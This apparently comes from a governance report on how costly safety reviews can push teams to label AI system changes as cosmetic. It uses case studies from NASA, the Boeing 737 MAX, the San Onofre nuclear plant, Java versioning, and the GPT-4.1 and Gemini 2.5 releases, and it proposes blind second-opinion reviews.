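The same problem can arise between the company and the public, so a team that applied its employer's threshold perfectly could still review too little. If a missed change did $20 million of harm in total and the company bore only $5 million, a review would be worthwhile for society at any probability above 0.25%, and all 400 changes would qualify. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition and the struggle to survive probably push frontier AI companies to take less care than is efficient against rare,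 extreme risks.

### What the team's own record leaves out

Because the cost model's thresholds are fixed, it explains why a team might favour the light route, but not why the team's standard would keep falling. That would require a change in the team's estimate of p, which poor feedback can cause.

Suppose the team sends the 80 medium-risk changes down the light route every quarter for a year. At a true rate of 4%, about 13 of the 320 changes will be substantive. The company will learn of one only if somebody notices the harm, reports it and connects it with the right change, when dozens of others may have gone live in the same week. If staff trace one in ten of these misclassifications to its cause, the team will hear of about one that year.

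The team would then estimate the rate from its records at 0.4%, below both its own threshold and the company's. Even a manager who bore the entire loss could sincerely conclude from those records that full review of such changes wastes money.

Unnecessary reviews are much easier to see. Of the 20 riskiest changes the team sends to full review each quarter, an average of 14 turn out to be harmless, and the team knows it spent $700,000 on them. If the team is busy and tries the light route for these 20 changes too, tracing only one failure in ten would make their 30% rate of substantive changes look like 3%. In more than half of quarters, it would trace no failures to them. A company that stopped full reviews altogether would release almost 11 substantive changes a quarter and learn of about one.

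One in ten is an assumption, and no AI company appears to have published its real figure. But incomplete records have misled even NASA, a careful organisation. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing the crew of seven. NASA had recorded four earlier losses of foam from the same part of the tank, and found two more when the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) had it re-examine its old images.

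Only 72 of the shuttle programme's 113 flights, including Columbia's last, had images good enough to show such a loss. Four recorded losses in the 112 earlier flights give a rate of 3.6%, but six losses in the 71 of those flights with usable images give 8.5%. NASA had been counting flights it couldn't check as flights without a loss. A company makes the same mistake if it assumes that every change it labelled cosmetic was labelled correctly unless someone complained.

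Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, expressed a similar worry about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system reads. Commenting on an essay by Johann Rehberger, he wondered whether anyone would care about the risk without a headline example of serious economic harm. Minor behavioural changes are even less likely than attacks to make headlines.

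### Precedents, deadlines and split changes

An engineer who isn't sure how to label a prompt edit will probably look up how her colleagues labelled the last similar one. If they called it cosmetic and nothing seemed to go wrong, she has a reason to do the same, and her label gives the next person another reason. After a year there may be ten labels that look like separate judgements, although only the first person thought hard about the question.

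*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) explains why precedent matters so much in a new technology. Older industries built up their safety norms over decades, often after accidents. AI companies are developing standards while they deploy their systems, and where there is no mature standard, current industry practice becomes the baseline. A company that has never defined "substantive" in measurable terms has little to consult except its previous labels.

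Deadlines change the calculation more directly because they make waiting more expensive. Suppose that delay in the weeks before a product launch raises the cost of a review from $50,000 to $160,000. The company's threshold rises to 3.2%, so it would still want full review for the same 100 changes, but the team's threshold rises to 32%, so it would no longer send any. The higher cost may be real, and a company might reasonably accept slightly more risk to meet an important date, but the team's response is out of proportion to the company's interest. The changes the team releases before the launch also become precedents for weeks without a deadline.

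*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence that people take more risks when they are losing a race. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing against an opponent, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Participants also responded to the opponent's last move, and the paper concludes that attitudes to risk alone did not explain their choices. The experiment was a simplified game that did not involve labelling software changes, so it supports a general effect of competition but not any particular size of effect on classification.

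Teams can also avoid a threshold by splitting a change into smaller edits. The team would send a change with a 12% chance of being substantive to full review. If an engineer released it as three edits, each might have a chance of about 4% and get only light review, though the combined chance would still be about 12%. If she split it into 13 edits, each would have a chance of just under 1%, which is below even the company's own threshold.

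Engineers have good reason to work in small steps, because small edits are easier to test and reverse. But a review costs roughly the same whether it covers a large change or a fragment of one. Separate reviews of three fragments would cost $150,000 and prevent no more harm than a single $50,000 review of the whole change. A review of any one fragment looks like a poor use of the reviewers' time. Reviewing the accumulated change against the baseline avoids this problem, as long as someone recognises that the fragments belong together.

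### Rasmussen's migration toward the boundary

In the cost model, one team makes one calculation. Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk for decades at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, gave an account in which many people contribute and nobody needs to calculate. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as movement within a space that has three boundaries. An organisation fails economically if it crosses the first, and its staff face an unacceptable workload at the second. The third is the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, beyond which an error or accident may follow.

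Inside this space, people have considerable freedom in how they do their jobs, and they keep trying small variations. Rasmussen compares these to Brownian motion, the random movement of molecules in a gas. But the variations don't stay random, because management rewards those that save money and workers discover those that save effort. Both pressures push work away from the economic and workload boundaries, so it is likely to migrate systematically toward the boundary of acceptable performance.

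At a company that updates an AI system, one engineer might run 300 test conversations before a release instead of the usual 500, and another might ask for one reader's approval instead of the usual two. If a shortcut saves an afternoon and causes no visible harm, other people adopt it. People keep using a slower method only if they can see some benefit, which is difficult when the benefit is a failure that didn't happen.

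Rasmussen also explains why people may not notice when they have reached the boundary. Hazardous systems normally have several defences, so a breach of one has no immediate effect. Engineers may label a change cosmetic partly because they expect a gradual release to reveal any problem. The people running the release may watch it less closely because they assume that risky changes have been through full review. Each assumption is sensible as long as the other defence is sound, but neither group can easily see when the other has relaxed. Rasmussen expected such defences to deteriorate systematically when pressure to cut costs dominates.

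A company can counter the pressure of ordinary work with training and safety campaigns. Rasmussen calls these a "counter gradient" and warns that they work only while they continue, because the pressure never stops. He also doubts that a wider safety margin alone would help much, since people tend to adapt to the margin and use it up. For example, a rule that doubled the number of test conversations might lead engineers to read each one less carefully.

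Rasmussen drew his account of migration largely from investigations of disasters, including Chernobyl and the chemical leak at Bhopal. Such investigations can show that migration preceded an accident, but they leave out organisations that cut costs for years and remained safe. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned the account into a computer simulation and reproduced the migration. The simulation shows that the pressures he described are enough to produce migration in principle, but not how fast a real company migrates, or whether it does at all.

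### Vaughan's normalization of deviance

Rasmussen's account concerns what people do, whereas the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how their idea of acceptable risk changes. She began with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, after rubber O-ring seals failed in a rocket booster. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she chose it because it looked like a typical case of misconduct by managers who ignored the rules. But she found in the archives that NASA had consistently followed a clear decision-making process.

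Her term for what had happened is the normalization of deviance. Engineers found damage that the design did not allow, judged that the shuttle could tolerate it, and flew again. After enough safe returns, flying with the damage no longer seemed like a departure from the standard. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, found the same process behind the loss of Columbia 17 years later, and identified three reasons why the warnings had seemed harmless at the time:

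- Mixed signals came when a flight with damage preceded one with less damage or none, which suggested that engineers had fixed the problem.
- Weak signals came from incidents so unusual that nobody expected them to happen again.
- Routine signals came so often that people took them as a sign that the machine was working as predicted.

After changes to an AI system, complaints might rise with one prompt edit and fall with the next, or an odd failure might seem to depend on a rare combination of settings. If every release brings a few dozen complaints, staff may stop treating them as evidence about that particular release.

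The Columbia case also closely parallels a change of label. The shuttle's design requirements prohibited shedding debris that would endanger the crew. When NASA designated a loss of foam an "In-Flight Anomaly", staff had to resolve the problem before the next launch or prove that it did not threaten safety. NASA had given that label to every loss it knew of from one part of the fuel tank. In October 2002, after a large piece came off the same part of the tank on the shuttle Atlantis, a group of image analysts recommended the label again, but managers chose the lower label "action".

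The lower label allowed the shuttle to keep flying while engineers looked for the cause. Managers first set a deadline after the next planned launch, then postponed it until after Columbia's flight as well. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the goal of completing part of the International Space Station on time had encouraged them to continue, and that each decision had seemed correct on its own. Engineers had added worsening damage to their record of normal experience, which the board likened to an "elastic waistband".

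Senior reviewers depended on the project teams for information and analysis, so they did not stop the process. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the way an organisation divides its work can hide how serious a problem is even when nobody conceals anything. In an AI company, a safety group might receive a monthly count of cosmetic changes but no description of them. The group then could not tell whether "cosmetic" still meant what it had meant a year earlier.

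Vaughan's account, unlike the cost model, implies that making a team bear more of the loss may not lead it to ask for more reviews. It should do so if the team knows that a change carries a 4% risk, but it may make no difference if the team has come to believe that the risk is 0.4%, which is below even the company's threshold of 1%. People who have followed every step of the procedure may be particularly hard to persuade that the risk is higher. Vaughan found that NASA's staff took their compliance with the rules as proof that they had done everything possible for safety.

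The two shuttle investigations are not fully independent support for Vaughan's theory, because she worked on the Columbia board's staff and the board's report uses her concepts. Barkett and colleagues apply those concepts to AI companies, along with lessons from the nuclear and aircraft industries. They argue that commercial pressure, past success, divided organisations and weak outside oversight are all present at AI companies, but acknowledge that their historical cases show how the process works, not how often it ends in failure. Investigators could measure NASA's deviation against its written design requirements. If a company has no such document, an outsider would find it much harder to show that normalization had taken place.

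### Choosing a change to fit the label

Some people know what counts as a substantive change and arrange their work to stay below that threshold. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, use the term "avoision" for behaviour that complies with the letter of the EU AI Act but defeats its purpose, and saves the company money. The term is an established one for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion.

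In one of their examples, a customer has bought a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, and wants to avoid the provider's duties that come with a substantial modification. Instead of fine-tuning the model, it might get the behaviour it wants by putting instructions and a few examples in the prompt. It could then argue that the change was too slight to be a substantial modification, even if applicants received the same scores a fine-tuned model would have given them.

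The financial motive is plausible. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that bringing a system into compliance could cost as much as €400,000 and that the Act could add up to 17% to development costs. These are upper estimates for compliance as a whole, not the price of reassessing one change.

The customer's legal argument looks weak, because the Act's definition depends on a change's effects and makes no exception for prompts. But a regulator would have to discover the change and test its effects before rejecting the argument. Yew and colleagues suggest that companies might also practise "benchmark shopping", choosing tests that make a model look less capable than it is. A team inside a company could similarly test an update only on tasks it expects the update not to affect.

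This is a prediction about how companies might behave. The Act was still new when Yew and colleagues wrote, and they found little documentation of such conduct under it, so they relied partly on examples from other areas of law. Prompts are also cheaper to change than weights and easier to restore, so preferring them does not prove avoidance. An internal message citing the legal threshold as the reason would be much better evidence. So would a sudden move from fine-tuning to prompts when the legal duties took effect, if costs and technology had stayed the same.

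Barkett and colleagues distinguish normalized deviance from the "amoral calculator" explanation of disasters, in which managers knowingly accept a danger because it pays. If a team has underestimated the risk, a company may get it to change its labels by showing it how many substantive changes it missed. That information won't give a team that is deliberately avoiding review a reason to stop, because the team already knows the risk.

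### Better judgement or a lower standard

A rising share of cosmetic labels can also mean that changes have become safer. In the 400-change example, the share rises from 75% to 95% when the team stops asking for full review of the 80 medium-risk changes. The same rise would be justified if engineers had learned to make those changes more safely and had cut the chance of a substantive effect from 4% to 0.5%. Sending them to full review would then be over-classification and a poor use of reviewers' time.

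Experience does teach people which changes are safe. A company that has quantized twenty models to 8 bits and fully tested each one has reason to worry less about the next. Rasmussen thought that working close to a known boundary might be safer than keeping an excessive margin that erodes unpredictably. NASA still stopped launches, sometimes for months, when its engineers found faults with a clear connection to the loss of a shuttle, such as malfunctioning wiring. Vaughan adds that hindsight draws attention to what preceded a disaster and away from the mistakes the same organisation avoided.

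A clean record is evidence of safety, but its strength depends on how many failures the company would have noticed. Barkett and colleagues therefore go too far when they call it logically invalid to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. Suppose staff trace no misclassifications in a year of 320 medium-risk changes. If they trace one case in ten, this result is about three times as likely at a true misclassification rate of 0.5% as at 4%, which is weak evidence that the changes are safe. If they traced every case, it would be almost 95,000 times as likely, which would be close to conclusive.

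In the example, the findings of a company's full reviews would mislead it on this question. About 9% of changes turn out to be substantive when the team sends 100 to full review, and 30% when it sends only the riskiest 20. The team appears to have become much better at choosing what to review, but the rate would be 30% whether or not the 80 changes it no longer sends were safe.

Other data could separate the two explanations:

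| What to examine | Expected if the team has learned | Expected if its standard has fallen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cosmetic-labelled changes that prove substantive under full testing | Steady or falling | Rising |
| Date of the evidence for a more lenient label | Before the labels changed | After they changed, or no evidence |
| Kinds of change that now get the lighter label | Mainly those the company has tested | Many kinds, including untested ones |
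| Labels for similar changes just before a deadline | About the same as at other times | More often cosmetic |

The first row provides the most direct evidence, which a company can obtain by fully testing a random sample of the changes it labelled cosmetic. The deadline comparison takes less work because it needs only existing records, but it has to compare similar kinds of changes. A careful team may hold back its riskiest changes until after a launch, which would legitimately raise the share of changes labelled cosmetic before it.

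A company could also test its current reviewers on old cases. Suppose in an earlier year it sent 400 changes to full review and found 37 of them substantive. It could give today's reviewers the original descriptions without the results and ask them to label each change. If they now call many of the 400 cosmetic but still pick out nearly all of the 37, they have learned to recognise harmless changes. If they label a dozen of the 37 cosmetic, the standard has probably fallen. The company would have to exclude reviewers who remembered the results, and cases where later improvements to the system had removed the original danger.

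## Cases and data from AI, aviation, nuclear power and software

The idea that costly reviews cause classification drift combines three claims: companies misclassify changes, the cost of review influences the label, and labelling gets worse over time. A case can support one of these without supporting the others. For example, an employee might write that a full review would cost too much and still choose the correct label. AI companies have published little evidence on any of the three. Better records exist in industries where investigators gained access to internal documents after accidents, and in software, where researchers can download a product and check its label.

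### Two release labels in AI

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, and said the model outperformed some of its existing models on certain tests, especially in programming. OpenAI normally publishes each release with a system card, a report on the model's safety tests, but it did not publish one for GPT-4.1. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quoted a spokesperson who said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate card.

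OpenAI itself decided not to call GPT-4.1 a frontier model. Doing so would have required at least a system card and, under the release process OpenAI described the following month, possibly red-teaming and tests for severe harm. It is not publicly known whether the extra work influenced the decision, and there is a reasonable explanation unrelated to it. A model can be better than older models at programming but less capable than the company's best, in which case it may add little to the most serious risks.

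OpenAI had planned to offer GPT-4.1 only to developers through its API but later added it to ChatGPT because users asked for it, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT*. TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI kept the model's label. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the safety considerations were substantial but different from those for frontier models. The company also opened a Safety Evaluations Hub and promised to publish its internal safety results more often.

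A label based on capability need not change when a model first offered to programmers is released to the general public. The earlier safety evidence might still need to be reviewed, because people ask a chatbot for different things than they ask a programming tool. A company can publish more than its own label requires, as Anthropic did four months later when it released test results for Claude Opus 4.1 that its policy did not require.

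Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report and labeled it "experimental", a term that describes a stage of development. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, called this an apparent violation of promises that Google had made to the US government and at international AI summits. Google published a model card on April 16, about three weeks after the release. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that an AI governance expert found the card "meager" and "worrisome".

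How Google labeled a model affected what it published and when. According to *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025), Google issues technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage and keeps some safety findings for a separate audit. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised one detailed technical report for the whole model family once the 2.5 series was generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals.

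This schedule makes some sense because an experimental model may change before its final release, and a long report could soon be out of date. But "experimental" depends on the company's plans for a model, while a risk label would depend on what the model can do and who uses it. The same card described Gemini 2.5 Pro as Google's most advanced model for complex tasks. As with GPT-4.1, no public document shows whether the work of writing a report influenced the label.

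Google's April card called the model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview", but when a newer version took that name in May, the company relabelled the older one "Experimental (03-25)". Google explained in a footnote to the updated card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, that it did this to tell the two versions apart. That is plausible, but anyone counting how a company's labels change over the years would need footnotes like this one or archived copies of the cards.

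Both companies were labelling the release of a whole model, which is similar to classifying a change to a deployed system but not the same. The known consequences concern the publication of reports, and a missing report does not prove that the company skipped the tests, so neither case establishes that a model received too little review.

### The 737 MAX and the word "new"

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient version of the Airbus A320 and decided to update its 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The new, larger engines did not fit in the old position under the wings, so engineers mounted them higher and further forward. In this position, engine thrust tended to push the nose up further when it was already pitched up steeply, which could make the wings lose lift. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically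 moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

Boeing employees met in May 2013 to discuss how to describe MCAS, according to records in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). An entry in Boeing's compliance database began with the problem that "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost", because manuals and training would have to change. An email summarising the meeting warned that if Boeing emphasised MCAS as a new function, there might be "greater certification and training impact".

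The group decided to keep using the name MCAS inside the company but describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system that also moved the stabiliser. An authorized representative, a Boeing employee who did certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), agreed to the plan.

This is unusually direct evidence that cost can influence a label, because the employees recorded the cost at the time as a reason for their choice. They cared partly because of pilot training. The FAA has five levels of extra training for pilots who move to a new version of an aircraft. At the lowest level, a pilot may only have to read highlighted pages of a manual, and nobody checks whether the pilot remembers them. Boeing designed the MAX to need no more than the second level.

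In its defence, Boeing wrote to the committee in September 2020 that its employees had told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS many times, by name, and had called it "new". The FAA classes MCAS as technically part of the speed trim system. No senior Boeing officials attended the 2013 meeting. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, acknowledged that Boeing had not hidden MCAS from regulators, but argued that the meeting was about how to describe it, not whether to disclose it.

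Both accounts can be true, since the group could have chosen a technically defensible description because it was cheaper. This is probably common near any threshold defined in words, where more than one label is defensible and people may choose between them based on cost.

The best evidence on whether the label was wrong comes from the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team of aviation regulators from several countries that examined the certification. The committee quotes the review's conclusion that Boeing and the FAA should have treated MCAS as novel. An earlier version existed on a Boeing tanker, but the MAX version differed from it in important ways. MCAS also used the stabiliser for a new purpose, to change how the control column felt to the pilot.

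The review team thought that if the FAA's technical staff had known the details of MCAS, they would probably have required an issue paper, a formal document for working through an unusual design question. That paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots use to raise the nose. The FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, sent to different groups. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general similarly found that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of speed trim that would activate only in limited conditions, so the FAA did not examine it closely.

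Boeing also had evidence before the meeting that MCAS could be dangerous. In a flight simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing never reported this to the FAA. In March 2016 the programme's leaders approved a redesign of MCAS. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed. The redesign would have been a natural time to reconsider the 2013 description, but Boeing's chief executive was still calling MCAS an extension of speed trim in his answers to the committee after its October 2019 hearing.

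A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The label was only one of several causes. Boeing had also let MCAS rely on one sensor at a time and had made poor assumptions about how quickly pilots would react. A closer review might have caught these weaknesses, but the review team's reasoning includes two steps that are only probable. If each had an 80% chance of being right, for instance, the chance that both were right would be 64%.

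Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the rules. If they are right, a company can follow every rule for classifying changes and still give a substantive one too little review.

### The test for changes at nuclear plants

American nuclear plants have a formal rule for dividing changes into two routes, known by its number in the federal regulations, 10 CFR 50.59. The owner of a plant may make a change without prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) if the change leaves the technical specifications in the plant's licence alone and does none of the following:

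- make an accident that the plant's safety analysis already covers, or a malfunction of important equipment, more than minimally more likely
- make the consequences of such an accident or malfunction more than minimally worse
- create the possibility of a new type of accident, or of a malfunction with a different result
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that contain radioactive material
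- depart from a method of calculation that the safety analysis relies on

If a change does any of these things, the owner must apply for a licence amendment and wait while NRC staff do their own safety evaluation. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee’s Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) describes how, in practice, the owner first screens a change to see whether it could matter, then writes an evaluation of any change that might. Industry guidance describes the rule as a threshold for regulatory review, "not the final determination of safety".

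The rule has the main parts a company would need to classify changes to an AI system. Its baseline is the plant's updated safety analysis report. Its criteria concern risk, so a large change can pass and a small one can fail. But the plant's owner applies the criteria and has to judge what counts as "more than minimal".

The rule also yields figures on how often each label is applied, and no AI company appears to have published similar figures. Plant owners carry out about 475 screenings and five full evaluations per reactor each year, or about 49,000 screenings and evaluations nationwide. About one screening in a hundred leads to an evaluation. This may be appropriate, since most changes at a power station are probably minor, but the inspector general gave no figure for how many of the other 99 screenings should have led to one.

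### The San Onofre steam generators

Southern California Edison used this rule when it replaced four steam generators at its San Onofre plant, a project expected to cost about $680 million. A steam generator contains thousands of thin tubes. Hot water from the reactor flows through them and boils the water around them into steam, which drives a turbine. The tubes also keep the radioactive water separate from the steam, so their condition matters for safety.

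Edison decided early to replace its steam generators under 50.59, without prior approval from the NRC. *Improving Like-for-like RSGs* (Olech, 2012), an article by an Edison employee, describes this as the "major premise" of the project. To make it possible, the new generators were to be "in-kind" replacements for the old ones. The article appeared in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International in the same month that one of the new generators began to leak.

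The label therefore helped determine the design. This can be reasonable, because staying close to a design that has worked for decades is often safer than starting again. But each new generator had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350, weighed 23.6 tons more than the old one, and used a different alloy and a new arrangement of the bars that stop the tubes vibrating.

After screening, Edison fully evaluated only three issues, all concerning methods of calculation. One was the replacement of a stress-analysis program with another whose results differed by no more than 1%. Edison marked the seven criteria that apply to physical changes as not applicable and concluded that it did not need a licence amendment. NRC inspectors looked at the file in 2009 and raised no objection.

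On January 31, 2012, less than a year after Edison finished installing the new generators in Unit 3, operators found a leak and shut the reactor down. Eight tubes later failed pressure tests. Inspectors concluded that the operators had responded correctly and protected the public. Edison never restarted either reactor and announced in June 2013 that both would close permanently.

The physical cause of the tube wear makes the label harder to judge. *Root Cause Analysis Report for tube wear*, by Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, which built the generators, explains that steam and water flowing above a critical speed can make tubes vibrate violently. Designers knew that tubes could vibrate sideways against the support bars, and had added supports to prevent it. At San Onofre the tubes instead slid back and forth along the bars and struck one another. Nobody had seen this in such a steam generator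 before, and under Japanese engineering guidance, designers did not need to consider it if they had prevented the sideways motion.

The wear was much worse in Unit 3 than in Unit 2, although the design was the same. Mitsubishi had improved its manufacturing between the two, partly by pressing the bars harder to reduce twist. Unit 3's parts fitted more exactly, so the bars gripped the tubes less firmly. Few reviewers would have classified the greater precision as a substantive change.

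Evidence is mixed on whether the need for regulatory approval discouraged design changes at San Onofre. *Officials rejected some changes to crippled San Onofre generators* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) says a Mitsubishi report revealed that officials had considered design changes before installation but rejected some of them, partly because they would need further regulatory approval. By the time of the article, the closure had cost the plant's operators $470 million. Edison denied that it had rejected changes simply to avoid an amendment. Its chief nuclear officer told the newspaper that Mitsubishi had never warned that flow conditions might damage the tubes, and that everyone had considered the design sound.

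Each company had a financial interest in blaming the other. Nuclear engineering professor Per Peterson of the University of California, Berkeley, read the report as showing that different bars might have prevented the problem, but nobody chose them because nobody knew this kind of vibration was possible. Olech's article is better evidence on motive because it was published before there was a failure to explain. It shows that Edison based its plans on the cheaper route, but not that it knowingly accepted a worse design to keep to that route.

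### A label that nobody could settle afterwards

The inspector general's staff interviewed 30 NRC employees and four current or former Edison employees. NRC officials disagreed about whether San Onofre had needed a licence amendment. The leader of the NRC's special inspection thought it had not needed one, but said his team might have missed something because it had examined only a sample. The acting director of the NRC's reactor office said he could not tell, because there might be gaps in what Edison had screened. A former deputy head of the regional office believed that Edison should have applied for an amendment and that the NRC would not have approved the design.

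This disagreement arose after the plant had failed, when experts had the documents in front of them. Part of the difficulty was missing information. The inspector general's staff compared Edison's screening with the plant's safety analysis report and found at least 14 changes in methods of calculation that Edison had not listed. The report was also an unreliable baseline because, according to the former deputy regional head, it omitted many changes Edison had made to the steam generators over 25 years. Even a careful reviewer who relied on the report would have compared the new design with an outdated description of the old generators.

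The NRC also appears to have read the rule generously. An owner may switch to a new calculation method without an amendment if the NRC has already approved it for the "intended" application. NRC staff closed one of their questions about San Onofre by relying on approvals for "similar" applications at other plants. They still recorded a minor violation, because Edison's stated reason for not needing an amendment was incorrect.

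A failure does not prove that the label was wrong. The NRC's main finding against Edison in December 2013 was that the company had not properly verified the design, an error it could have made with or without a licence review. The label kept the NRC from examining the design before installation, but a review might also have missed the problem, because the industry did not know about this kind of vibration.

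Edison's choice was also the usual one. Since 1989, 53 of the 65 plants with steam generators had replaced them under 50.59, and only six had replaced them after a licence amendment. The inspector general did not compare the two groups. A comparison would be informative, particularly if the six replacement designs were as close to the originals as the other 53 were. The NRC (2015) later announced 17 actions to improve its oversight, including actions to better ensure that plants follow 50.59.

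### Version numbers in software

Data on software libraries include counts of misclassified changes, which the accident cases can't provide. A library is a collection of code that other programs use, and thousands of Java libraries are available from a public repository called Maven Central. Many of their developers follow semantic versioning, the convention of raising the first number in a version only for incompatible updates. A release numbered as minor is therefore misclassified if it contains a breaking change, one that stops existing programs from working.

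Researchers can find many of these errors automatically by comparing the functions that other programs can call in each version. Raemaekers, van Deursen and Visser (2014), in *Semantic Versioning versus Breaking Changes*, examined seven years of releases from Maven Central. About a third of all releases contained at least one breaking change, and the share was the same for minor releases as for major ones, so a developer could infer almost nothing from the label "minor" about whether an update would break her program. Compliance with the convention improved only marginally over the period.

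Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues (2022) repeated the study in *Breaking Bad?*, correcting some limitations in its method and adding seven more years of data. They found much higher compliance, with 83.4% of 119,879 upgrades following the convention. The error rate among minor releases is somewhat higher than the remaining 16.6%, because the total includes major releases, which are allowed to break things and so can't violate the rule. They also found that compliance had increased significantly over time.

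Most of the errors did little damage. Breaking changes affected only 7.9% of the programs that used these libraries, mainly because the changes tended to be in code that no other program used. A company that measured its own misclassification rate would likewise need to distinguish how often a label is wrong from how often a wrong label matters.

Neither count shows why developers chose particular version numbers. Changing the first number instead of the second takes no extra work, though it may discourage users from upgrading. The improvement over time is still relevant because it shows that labels can remain reliable when developers choose their own. Library developers can use a program to check compatibility before they pick a number, and when they get it wrong, other people's software may fail to compile the same day. An AI company usually has neither an automated compatibility check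 nor such quick evidence of a mistake.

For the same reason, the software rates can't be used to estimate the rate at an AI company. Comparing library interfaces also misses a kind of error that matters more for AI. If a function keeps its name and inputs but starts returning different results, a tool that compares only interfaces would count the release as compatible. Almost every change to a language model is of this kind, because users type into the same box and get different answers.

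### Evidence for each claim

The cases differ in which of the three claims they support:

| Case | Was the label wrong? | Did cost influence it? | Did labelling get worse over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Not established | Not known | No evidence |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not established | Not known | No evidence |
| 737 MAX | Yes, according to the regulators' joint review | Yes, according to Boeing's own records | The description stayed the same after a redesign |
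| San Onofre | NRC officials disagreed | Edison planned around the cheaper route, but denied rejecting safer designs to keep it | The baseline document had fallen out of date |
| Java libraries | In at least one upgrade in six | Not measured | No, compliance improved |

The evidence of misclassification is solid because it comes from both a detailed investigation and a large count. The best evidence on cost comes from one company, and Edison's plans support it. Boeing's records are persuasive partly because employees wrote them years before anyone had to defend the decision. But investigators found them only after two crashes, in a search that covered an estimated 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others.

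Employees on projects that never fail may write similar emails. If remarks about the cost of review are just as common on projects where the label proved right, they don't predict errors, even if cost did influence the choice of label. Testing this would require a similar search of successful projects' records, which companies have little reason to open to outsiders. The lack of such emails from OpenAI or Google is also weak evidence, because no investigator has published a comparable collection of their internal documents.

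There is hardly any evidence that misclassification becomes more common over time. At Boeing a description stayed in use after the design had changed, and at San Onofre a baseline went out of date, but neither case measures how often people chose the wrong label from year to year. Greater use of a route that requires less review would not be enough evidence either. In 1999 the NRC revised 50.59 so that plants could make changes with minimal safety impact without prior approval. If owners used the rule more often afterwards, part of the increase would have come from that decision, not from drift. The only real series over time, from the Java libraries, shows improvement.

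Public failures can't show how often changes are misclassified, because their number also depends on how often a misclassified change leads to a public failure, and neither rate is known. American nuclear plants carry out roughly 49,000 screenings and evaluations a year. If owners got 0.1% of them wrong, they would misclassify 49 changes a year, and if one in 500 of those led to a public failure, there would be about one such failure every ten years. If owners instead got 2% wrong, or 980 a year, but only one in 10,000 led to a public failure, there would be just as many public failures despite twenty times as many errors.

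## Second opinions on the classification

A team that pays for its own full reviews will often request fewer than the company would want. A second opinion gives part of the decision to someone who does not pay for the review and who independently judges the change's label before release. Most software teams already have colleagues read each other's edits, but they mainly check that the code works. A second reviewer of the label has to decide whether the earlier safety evidence still applies.

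### The procedure

Take the engineer who shortened the system prompt of a customer-service assistant. A second opinion on her change could go as follows:

1. She submits the exact edit, her test results, her label and her reason for it.
2. The second reviewer receives the edit and the results, along with the baseline version and a list of the safety tests it passed. The engineer's label and reason stay hidden.
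3. The reviewer chooses a label and writes down a reason. Only then does she see the engineer's.
4. If both chose "cosmetic", the prompt takes the light route. If both chose "substantive", it goes to full review.
5. If they disagree, the company applies a rule it fixed in advance, and keeps both reasons on file.

Hiding the first label from the second reviewer is difficult. If either person can require full review, a change that the engineer calls substantive will get one anyway, so a second opinion on it adds little. But a reviewer who receives only changes labelled cosmetic knows the first label every time. The company therefore has to mix in some changes labelled substantive, or old changes whose true effects it knows from earlier full reviews. The engineer's description can also reveal her label, as "small tone edit" does, so the reviewer should read the edit before the description.

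Where the reviewer works also matters. A colleague on the same team understands the system but has the same deadline. A reviewer from a neighbouring team doesn't have that deadline, but she may be lenient in the hope of similar treatment when her own changes are reviewed. A central safety group with its own budget has neither problem. An outside firm is even further removed from the team, but it needs time to learn how the system works and may want the company to renew its contract.

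A reviewer can also be too independent. If she bears none of the cost of reviews but is blamed for every missed problem, she has good reason to call every change substantive. A company would have to track her unnecessary escalations as well as her misses.

### Three rules for disagreements

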